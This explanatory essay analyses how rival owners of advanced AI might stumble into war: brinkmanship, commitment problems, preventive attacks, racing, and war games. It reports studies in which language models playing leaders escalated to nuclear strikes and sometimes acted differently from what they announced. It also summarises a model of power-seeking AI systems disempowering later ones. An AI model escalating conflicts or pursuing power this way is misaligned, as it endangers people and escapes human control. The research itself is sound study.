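Anyone can make a verbal threat, so an owner that wants rivals to believe its threats has to do something a bluffer would avoid. Fearon gives the example of mobilising troops, which creates a real risk of war and so appeals less to a government that isn't prepared to fight. A rational government may therefore risk a war that neither side wants to show that it is serious. The economist Thomas Schelling described this practice, known as brinkmanship, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as a "threat that leaves something to chance".

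Brinkmanship lets owners use weapons that no sane leader would fire first. Suppose two owners dispute a concession worth 50, and each would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. Neither would start that war on purpose, but one might put its automated strike systems on alert if this carried only a 2% risk of war, an expected loss of 20. The alert would look worthwhile if it had more than about a 40% chance of winning the concession. The rival can reason in the same way and respond with its own alert. After ten such steps, there is an 18% chance that war has broken out without either side choosing it.

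### Why owners carry out threats

Other threats are promises to do definite harm. An owner might tell a rival to withdraw its troops or lose its power grid. If the rival refuses, shutting down the grid will not win the concession, and it may provoke retaliation. The owner may do it anyway to keep its future demands credible, or because it made the threat in public and fears looking weak at home. Such pressures make a threat more believable but also harder to drop.

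An owner could go further and have an AI system carry out the threat automatically. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control. But a target might not believe that the system exists, or might miss the deadline because its own ministries disagree. The system would then carry out the threat even if the owner now wanted to withdraw it.

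Two owners can also make incompatible threats. Each commits to accepting only certain settlements and punishing anything else, without knowing what the other has committed to. Clifton calls this the problem of incompatible commitments in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni.

A small model shows how this can happen to two careful owners. They have 100 to divide, and each can secretly bind itself to demand 70 and to attack if it gets less. If neither does so, they split the prize equally. If only one does, it gets 70 and the other takes 30. If both do, both attack, and each loses 100. Let q be the chance that the other owner has bound itself. Binding oneself is the better choice when:

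70(1 − q) − 100q > 50(1 − q) + 30q

This simplifies to q < 2/15, or about 13%. If each owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has made such a commitment, both will commit and both will have to attack. They could avoid this if each could see whether the other had committed before deciding. But the owner that committed first would then get the 70, so each would have a reason to commit quickly.

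### Whether two powers misjudge each other less than many

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, an essay from the late 1980s, Waltz argues that many powers are more likely to make such mistakes than two. When there are only two great powers, neither doubts who threatens it or who has to respond. Their typical mistake is overreaction, which at worst wastes money on weapons or leads to limited wars. When there are several, each may leave an aggressor for someone else to deal with, and the aggressor may hope that its opponents will not unite, as Bethmann Hollweg and Hitler both hoped. Waltz considers this miscalculation worse than overreaction because it is more likely to end in a major war.

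The number of possible mistakes of this kind grows quickly with the number of owners. If one of five owners attacks another, it has to guess which of the three bystanders will help the victim, and there are eight possible combinations. With ten owners, there are eight bystanders and 256 combinations.

Waltz also thought that allies of roughly equal strength drag one another into wars. Germany felt it had to support Austria-Hungary in 1914 because it would otherwise have been alone. But when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could oppose them because its security did not depend on its allies. Two dominant AI owners might have less freedom than the Cold War superpowers did. American AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan, so Washington could not be as detached about a crisis there as it was about Suez.

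Deutsch and Singer (1964), however, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), summarises their two main reasons. With more powers, each has to divide its attention, so an arms race between any two is less likely to get out of control. Countries also form cross-cutting ties, in which opponents on one issue are allies on another. These ties make lasting hatred less likely and leave more neutral parties to mediate.

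The two sides disagree about the effect of divided attention. An owner with one rival can give that rival its full attention, while an owner with nine can give each an average of 11%. Deutsch and Singer argue that this calms arms races, but Waltz argues that it makes governments miss warnings. Both effects could be real. Less attention might help when the danger is that rivals overreact to each other's moves, and hurt when an owner is quietly preparing an attack.

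Deutsch and Singer thought that even systems with many powers would destroy themselves in the long run, though more slowly than a world split into two tight camps. They hoped that a growing number of powers would allow time to find a better basis for world order, provided that the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed. On that view, additional independent powers are useful, but may not be if they have the means of mass destruction.

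Wayman argues that both camps could be right because they mean different things by "bipolar". Waltz was mainly concerned with how many states hold most of the power, and Deutsch and Singer with whether states have formed two hostile blocs. One can occur without the other, as in the Second World War, when Europe had two blocs but several major powers.

Wayman tested both ideas on the great powers between 1815 and 1965. He counted power as bipolar when the top two states held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities. Power was more widely spread in 34% of the years, and 27% of the wars began in those years, which is no more than chance would predict. But three quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of the wars under bipolar power were small. In the twentieth century, there tended to be less war after alliances became less divided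 into blocs, but in the nineteenth century the pattern was, if anything, the reverse.

These results rest on few wars and depend heavily on definitions. Monteiro treats all of 1816–1945 as multipolar, whereas Wayman's measure classes many of those years as bipolar. Waltz himself did not think that two powers were enough to explain the long peace after 1945 and gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons, so the Cold War is weak evidence that two AI owners would be safe. Wayman's distinction may be more useful for AI than his correlations. Five owners divided into two hostile alliances could face most of the dangers of both arrangements, because each side would see one enemy everywhere and would also depend on allies it could not control.

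### Why more pairs need not mean more wars

Another argument against having many owners is that more pairs of them could fight. Among n owners there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. The table shows the chance of at least one fight in a given year if each pair independently has a 1% chance of fighting, and how low each pair's chance would have to be to keep the total risk at 1%.

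| Owners | Pairs | Chance of at least one fight at 1% per pair | Chance per pair that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 0.02% |

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used this formula to count "interaction opportunities" between groups of states. Wayman reports that Bueno de Mesquita found a correlation of 0.32 between the number of opportunities in the twentieth century and the amount of war over the next five years. Wayman objects that the formula treats all groups as equally important. In 1960, one of the eleven groups consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Including it raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as including NATO would have.

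Most pairs of owners have nothing to fight about. Canada and Denmark, for example, could both own powerful AI without becoming more likely to go to war with each other. A new owner may also reduce the danger between existing owners, for example by promising to defend whoever is attacked or by offering to mediate. Total risk rises only if the new owner's disputes add more danger than its presence removes. A sixth owner that is hostile to two of the existing five is much more dangerous than one that trades with all of them.

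### Capabilities that nobody can count

Waltz distinguishes relative weapons from absolute ones. Conventional weapons are relative, because a state's safety depends on how its army compares with its rivals', so governments constantly make that comparison and sometimes get it wrong. Nuclear weapons are absolute, because a state that can certainly retaliate gains little from having more of them, and it needs only a rough count. AI seems closer to conventional weapons. Whether one side's AI can break into a network depends on the other side's defences, so an owner needs a precise comparison that it will seldom have.

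An AI model's abilities are harder to observe than a missile silo. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows at best how much computing power is inside. Companies also keep some models private, and abilities can appear suddenly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into a simulated company network on every attempt, while an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. An intelligence estimate that is six months old could therefore be badly wrong. Such misjudgements by a rival are most dangerous to owners that have no secure nuclear forces.

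AI could also shorten the time for bargaining. Payne cites James Johnson's argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on. The warnings of July 1914 failed even though diplomats had weeks to exchange them. If AI systems can attack and respond within minutes, a government might have to decide whether an alert is a bluff before its diplomats can contact the other side.

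### Whether capable agents would still fight

AI might also make it easier to bargain honestly. Clifton considers highly capable AI agents that negotiate with one another. Such an agent could let the other side inspect a copy of itself, which no human diplomat can do. Two agents could also build a successor system to carry out their treaty, so that neither could later break it. Binding agreements would also let them toss a coin for something they cannot divide, since the loser would have to accept the result.

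Inspection could solve the problem Japan faced in 1904 if the inspectors reveal only what a bargain requires. Each side might send a copy of its AI into a sealed computer, where the copies examine each other's secrets, work out who would probably win and report only a fair split. The owner that had found the flaw in its rival's network would get a larger share without revealing where the flaw was.

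Clifton gives several reasons why capable agents might fight anyway:

- The ability to start a destructive conflict may come before the ability to inspect another agent or design a trustworthy successor. In the meantime, AI systems might bargain no better than people do.
- Making an agent more transparent may take time, and an owner that stops to do it could fall behind its rivals.
- Some agents may be too complex for anyone to verify. The only way to learn how willing they are to fight might be to run expensive simulations of what they would do.
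- Better inspection and firmer promises do not remove incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to commit themselves before they know what others have done.

Partial improvements could make things worse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments may encourage more threats. For example, an owner that makes ten threats a year and whose targets defy half of them would carry out five. If better commitment technology cuts defiance to 10%, threats become more profitable, and the owner might make 100 a year and carry out ten.

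One proposal in Clifton's essay tries to make carried-out threats harmless. Designers would give an AI system a "surrogate goal", so that it reacts to a threat of some harmless act, such as running a simulation of clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. An extortionist could then get the same concessions by threatening the harmless act, and nobody would suffer if the AI refused and the threat was carried out. But the extortionist would have to believe that the goal is real, and a malicious extortionist would still prefer to do actual harm.

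Clifton also assumes for much of the argument that conflict harms the agents. An agent that wants to hurt its opponent doesn't see the opponent's losses as something to avoid, so it would accept fewer bargains. Training could produce such spite by accident. If designers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by giving up some of its own score to reduce everyone else's.

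Human owners add another difficulty, because a government can show a rival exactly how its negotiating AI will behave and then replace the AI the next morning. Inspecting a system reassures a rival only if the owner cannot easily retrain it, replace it or launch an attack without it.

### Simulated crises between AI models

Some researchers have tested whether language models escalate conflicts when playing national leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of a single model run all eight nations in each simulation. All five models tested escalated to some extent, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

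Payne's February 2026 study put rival models against each other in longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

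On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores that ranked them. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was an accident.

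| Model | Games in which it reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | Games in which it reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 95% of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the options above that level are threats against cities rather than strikes, so the rate of use may be somewhat lower. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that an accident turned into full war.

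Of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", only 27% led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. An owner facing a last chance may act very differently than it has before, so a rival that judges it by its record can badly misjudge what it will do.

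Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them, which were also more alarming. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had used nuclear weapons. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no bargain that both preferred to fighting. This makes the lack of concessions less surprising, and it means the experiment cannot show why owners miss such a bargain. The experiment is better evidence of how the models misread each other's resolve.

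Much stronger models have since replaced all three. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and was already an older model when Payne published. Because the study covers only 21 games, he presents his results as broad patterns rather than precise rates.

The results don't reliably predict how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons. No government has used one in war since 1945, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The simulations are more relevant to owners who take advice from such systems or let them act. A government that tested an AI adviser only in slow, open-ended exercises might conclude that the adviser was cautious, then get very different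 advice on the last day of an ultimatum.

Every game in Payne's study had two players, and Payne leaves crises with several parties to future work. A third power could have mediated, joined the weaker side, or given each of the others one more rival to misread.

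## When owners attack to stop a rival or keep a lead

An owner that has no quarrel with a rival today may still attack it for fear of what the rival will be able to do in a few years. Such a war can start even when neither side is bluffing or misreading the situation, because one of them expects to lose ground.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

An owner makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes a rival is about to attack. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in June 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was years away from a bomb. Textbooks usually class Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967 as pre-emptive, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to strike. An AI owner would be acting preventively if it bombed a data centre because the model in training there could dominate the world in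 two years, and pre-emptively if it disabled a rival's drones because its spies expected them to take off that night.

Both kinds of fear can grow out of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. A state that takes steps to protect itself can make others feel less safe, and when they respond, it feels less safe too. Suppose a government builds an AI system to find flaws in its own networks. The same system could find flaws in a neighbour's networks, so the neighbour builds one too, and the first government takes this as a sign of hostility. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that AI worsens the dilemma because outsiders can tell very little about what a system is for from datasets, code and private computing clusters.

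Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes an extreme version of the problem, the "Type-2a vulnerability", in which a technology gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilisation and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, an incentive to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". If either superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear weapons by attacking first, each would have known that the other was tempted to attack, and each would have had to worry that the other might attack out of fear of being attacked.

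Such worry can lead to war even when both owners prefer peace. Suppose each owner loses nothing if peace holds, 10 if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. It should strike if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 10%. An owner who puts that chance at 5% will wait. But if it learns that its rival fears a 15% chance of being hit, it should expect the rival to strike, so it has to strike as well. If both sides can retaliate, an owner might lose 95 by striking first, and should do so only if it is nearly certain of being attacked. Whether AI could make a first strike safe therefore matters even to owners who would never attack for gain.

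### Why a rising owner cannot buy peace

A declining owner and a rising one should be able to make a deal, since both would lose something in a war. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why they may fail even with complete information. Patell and Guest apply his reasoning to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

Suppose two owners are dividing something worth 1 in the present and 3 in the future. The declining owner would have a 60% chance of winning a war now, which would cost each side 0.4. If it waits, its chance falls to 10%, and war would cost each side 0.3. The winner takes everything from then on. For the declining owner, war now is worth:

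0.6 × (1 + 3) − 0.4 = 2.0

To keep the peace, the rising owner can offer the declining owner everything at stake in the present, which is worth 1. But later it will concede only what the declining owner could then get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 3 − 0.3 = 0. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining owner, which attacks because fighting now is worth more.

The riser gets only 0.4 × 4 − 0.4 = 1.2 from fighting, so both owners would do better to avoid war and agree on any division of the 4 that gives the declining owner between 2.0 and 2.8. To reach even the bottom of that range, the riser would have to give up a third of the future. It can promise to do so, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong.

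If the declining owner expected a 50% chance of winning later, it could count on 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.2 from the future. Peace could then be worth as much as 2.2, and the two owners could avoid war. They could avoid it as long as the chance of winning later was above about 43%.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a state with powerful AI would find it hard to bind itself. The first is the "power shift" problem. A fine or a loss of reputation that seems serious today might seem trivial to a government whose economy AI had made many times larger. The second is the "type shift" problem. Intentions change because leaders leave office and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

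In their model, a rival that fears domination compares two losses. War costs it c, and being dominated costs it V. If p is the chance that a well-meaning leader will have turned aggressive by the time it has the power, the rival holds back only when:

p ≤ c/V

If domination would be 20 times as bad as war, a government has reason to attack once it thinks the chance of domination is above 5%. It could be entirely convinced that a president would keep a promise not to misuse superintelligence and still think there was more than a 5% chance that a successor would break it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* therefore says that believable commitments of this kind are probably the biggest single way to reduce the risk of war over AI, though a very difficult one.

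Agreements to slow down together can also weaken as AGI gets closer. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game in which two states repeatedly choose whether to comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. As both come to believe that AGI is near, they have less time left to punish cheating. Suppose cheating gains a state 10 and its rival can impose penalties worth 2 a year. With ten years left, the penalties add up to 20, so the state loses by cheating. With three years left, they add up to 6, so it gains by cheating even if its rival detects it at once.

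### Sudden and gradual shifts

Powell argues that the speed of a decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the 4 in the example is made up of four periods worth 1 each, and each side in a war loses a tenth of whatever is still at stake. As before, the declining owner's chance of winning falls from 60% to 10%, but now it does so in stages.

| Period | Chance of winning a war | Value of war to the declining owner | Most that peace can be worth |
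|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.0 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |

In any period, peace can give the declining owner all of that period's value plus what it could get by fighting in the next one. In the first period this is 1 + 1.05 = 2.05, just above the value of war. The owner ends up as weak as before, but it never has a reason to attack, because the riser can give it enough at each stage to make waiting worthwhile.

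This table better fits a slow spread of AI through the economy and the armed forces, while the original example fits a breakthrough that transforms a military within months. An owner's decision may therefore depend as much on how fast it expects AI to change things as on how powerful it expects AI to become.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

The most direct study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They deliberately take a political rather than a technical view, assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues and asking how governments would react. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the later version of the study:

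- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the different ways of stopping the rival would be
- how much each of them would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

An attack is most likely when leaders expect a large shift in power that would leave them at the mercy of a hostile rival, and think that force would prevent it without intolerable losses. The danger is greatest if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first owner's lead to last.

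Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They found that war was unlikely, but that an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely to cause one than an attempt to prevent a monopoly. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings, but the second now refers to "preventive attacks" rather than preventive war. The distinction is useful because an owner could sabotage a rival's data centre without killing anyone. Such an attack would become large-scale destructive use only if it damaged something like a power grid or hospitals, or if the victim retaliated and the fighting spread.

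Powell's model suggests that a monopolist might be quicker to attack partly because it has more to lose by waiting and a better chance of winning now. A state that already has AGI might have a 90% chance of winning a war now but only a 50% chance once its rival catches up. With the same stakes as before, war now is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 = 3.2 to that state, and peace is worth at most 2.2. A rival that is already weak and will get slightly weaker might have a 20% chance of winning now and a 10% chance later. War now is worth only 0.4 to that rival, while peace can be worth up to 1.0.

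The monopolist also knows more, because it can see what its own system does, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast about a technology that nobody has yet. This second reason may be the stronger one, because the two sides could be evenly matched before AGI exists, and the weaker side's position would then be much more like the first example, where attacking was the better option.

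Until its lead is secure, the first owner of AGI has a reason to attack every laboratory trying to catch up, which complicates the case for unipolar control. A secure sole owner would have no rival to fear. Supporters of a sole owner want it to police others, for example by shutting down anyone who builds a competing system. When the laboratory belongs to a state that refuses to close it, shutting it down is a preventive attack. Some American officials reasoned this way when the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, but Truman rejected their advice.

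Several owners have little reason to attack each other preventively while they are roughly level. The danger comes when one begins to pull ahead, which is more likely with more owners. If each of five owners has an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will alarm the others. But with more owners, some will also be close behind the one that breaks through, so its lead will be shorter and less frightening.

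The danger is therefore likely to be greatest during the change from one arrangement to the other. Even if a government is right that a world with one owner would be peaceful, it could cause a war by trying to become that owner.

### Why governments might hold back

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of the range and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, at the high end. As Delaney summarises it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres, or even with strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Whether states should adopt sabotage as a standing policy is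 a separate question from whether they would resort to it in a crisis.

One reason to expect restraint is that nobody can say when the time to attack has come. AI improves with every release, and no single event clearly marks a threshold as a nuclear test does. A government that thinks a rival's next model might be dangerous can always wait for the one after it, and each delay is reasonable on its own.

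Poor intelligence about a rival makes waiting even more attractive. An attacker would need to know where the rival trains its best model, how far the work has got and who holds copies. If it destroys one building and a copy of the parameters survives elsewhere, it has started a conflict and gained perhaps a few months. Rendall and colleagues note that states might try cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme, but say it is unclear whether these would work.

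The most likely targets also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training software. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is consistent with this view. Israel bombed facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States both bombed Iran's in 2025. None of the countries attacked had a nuclear weapon. American officials considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s but decided against it before China's first nuclear test in October 1964. Soviet officials raised the idea of attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 but also held back.

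Lastly, leaders may not believe that superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without evidence or experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction. Suppose the declining owner in Powell's example sees only a 20% chance that AI will cut its odds from 60% to 10%, and otherwise expects them to stay at 60%. If they stay at 60%, the future is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.5 to it. Peace then has an expected value of up to 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2, compared with 2.0 for war. The owner should attack only if it thinks the chance of the fall to 10% is above one third.

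Patell and Guest divide this uncertainty into three parts. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival puts the probabilities of these at 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the ones before, it faces a combined risk of 6%. A state that would tolerate a 10% risk will then stay at peace. But if it becomes certain of the first two, its estimate of the risk rises to 30%, even though American intentions have not changed.

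### Why they might attack anyway

States are less likely to attack a rival while they doubt that its AI could disarm them, but that doubt could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Leaders already talk as though a great deal depends on who wins the AI race. The same paper quotes President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president can say this without believing that an AI lead would let China disarm the United States, but a foreign government has to decide how literally to take it.

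Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could persuade leaders that a rival's progress is intolerable, but if advisers keep quiet, leaders will make decisions about a technology they don't understand. Clark considers the case for informing leaders natural but not conclusive.

Nuclear weapons may also restrain governments less than the record of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles near its coast. They argue that a state might run a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike many of his advisers wanted, and settled for a deal. The crisis is better evidence that leaders will take dangerous steps short of an attack than that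 they will attack.

Fear of a disarming strike may also lead states to hand nuclear decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would protect them against a strike on their leaders, but it would also leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

These fears could lead to war over Taiwan, which makes chips that American AI companies rely on. China claims the island, and the United States arms it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

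Taiwan's position weakens some of the reasons for restraint. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI could blockade the island, cutting off new chips for everyone who depends on its factories. It would not have to strike the United States, a nuclear-armed country, or find out which data centre held the best model. The American government might mistake an ordinary Chinese military exercise for the start of an attempt to seize the factories. China's desire to slow American AI would also be hard to separate from its desire to control Taiwan, so neither side could be sure what would satisfy the other.

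A blockade would have serious drawbacks as a way to win the AI race. All existing American data centres and the leading models would keep running, so it would do little to stop an owner who was already close to AGI. It would also badly damage China's own trade. A blockade makes more sense for a government that expects the race to last many years and the supply of new chips to decide who wins.

Data centres themselves could become less tempting targets. Clark quotes the RAND study's recommendation to develop AI at dispersed, hardened and duplicated sites, so that no attack on a few of them could stop it. An attacker with a 70% chance of destroying each of ten sites has less than a 3% chance of destroying them all. This protection makes an attack on a leader less likely. But it works equally well for a rival trying to catch up, which could lead a monopolist to attack before the rival has finished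 building.

### Whether uncertainty or clarity is more dangerous

Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. In this "pre-AGI zone", states know that something transformative may be coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other's limits.

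From this she concludes that faster development could be safer, as long as rivals can track it. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and how computing power is used, but not the underlying code. AGI could then help keep the peace by forecasting how the other side would see a move. For instance, a government considering a blockade could ask the system how the target's leaders would probably interpret it and where the crisis might spread.

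The risk of war accumulates over a long period of ambiguity. If each uncertain year carried a 2% risk, the total would be about 33% over 20 years and 10% over five. In this example, shortening the period from 20 years to five would be worthwhile unless the extra speed itself added more than about 23 percentage points of risk.

In Powell's model, rapid change produces the sudden loss of power that makes a declining owner attack. Both sides in the model already have complete information, so more information would not prevent the war. Better information could even cause one. The owner who held back when it put the chance of collapse at 20% would attack if published test results convinced it that the chance was 90%. Openness should calm rivals who learn that they are evenly matched, but it could panic one who learns that it is about to fall hopelessly behind.

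Kreps's historical comparison is also inconclusive. Relations between the superpowers became less dangerous after 1962 partly because they understood each other better, but both were also putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a first strike, which may have reduced the danger just as much.

Kreps acknowledges that openness is hard to arrange. A state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage, and a government counting on a temporary lead has reason to keep quiet. Several owners might also share a forecasting system with flawed assumptions and all make the same mistake. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would allow a long period of ambiguity. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher writing in the same collection, expected much faster progress, with AI doing almost all economically valuable computer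 work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is nearly right, the ambiguity will be brief and a sudden shift will be a more serious problem.

### When the first system could suppress the second

An owner that wants to keep a monopoly may not be able to. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when a first AGI could permanently disempower later ones. The actors in their model are AI systems pursuing power for themselves, without human owners, so the model describes a world where people have already lost control. Its treatment of timing is still useful for thinking about states and companies.

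The outcome depends on three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the first system needs to prepare an attack that would disempower an undefended rival. Defence time is how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and the lag is how far behind the first it starts. The first system prevails if:

attack time < lag + defence time

If the lag is 60 days and the defence takes 20, the second system is safe after 80 days, so an attack that takes 90 days to prepare comes too late. If the defence takes 40 days, the second system is not safe until 100 days have passed, so the same attack succeeds. The time each system takes to become dangerous makes no difference if it is the same for both, because it delays attack and defence equally.

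A defender who can prepare as fast as the attacker still loses, because the attacker has a head start. The first system is certain to prevail if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe someone who expects a lag of months but thinks attacks and defences take days. The probabilities in that example give at least a 92% chance that one system ends up alone. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance is only about 0.3%.

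They tentatively prefer the outcome with several systems, because some of them would probably share human goals. But they acknowledge that persistent war among AI systems could reverse this judgement, since people might die as bystanders.

The model assumes that the first system attacks as soon as it can, whereas a human owner such as a government has to weigh the losses a war would bring and whether its officials would take part. The model also assumes that the second system starts with no defence, but a state with missile submarines already has one that long predates any AGI. An attacker with a large lead might therefore still be decades too late to strike an undefended rival.

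In the model, a smaller attack, such as sabotaging a data centre, could also lengthen a rival country's lag without disempowering it. A monopolist that led by only three months but needed five years to prepare a disarming strike could not finish in time without sabotage. If it could set its rivals back by three months every three months, it would keep its lead for as long as the sabotage worked and nobody retaliated. Limited attacks to preserve a monopoly could therefore give the monopolist time to prepare a much larger one, and a rival that recognised this would have a strong reason to fight early.

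### War games about an AI race

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival over AGI, so researchers have asked people to play out the decision. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to signs of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, but bypassing those procedures could remove a chance for an official to point out that the intelligence is weak.

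RAND has since designed a game, Breakwater, that deals directly with preventive attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game, in which the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry to secure its own lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. Players can use military force, cyberattacks and other measures that go beyond normal peacetime conduct. The designers want to find out under what conditions players resort to such measures, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

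RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Such games are more useful for finding options that analysts had overlooked than for estimating how often real leaders would choose them. Players know that no one will be harmed, which may make them bolder than a president would be. They are also asked to take AGI seriously from the start, which removes much of the disbelief that might keep a real government from attacking.

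## How racing affects harmful use

An owner that fears a rival is more likely to try to outrun it than to bomb its data centres. Researchers have built many models of such races, and most imply that racing makes a catastrophe more likely. In these models the catastrophe is usually an accident, so the results may not apply to deliberate attacks.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

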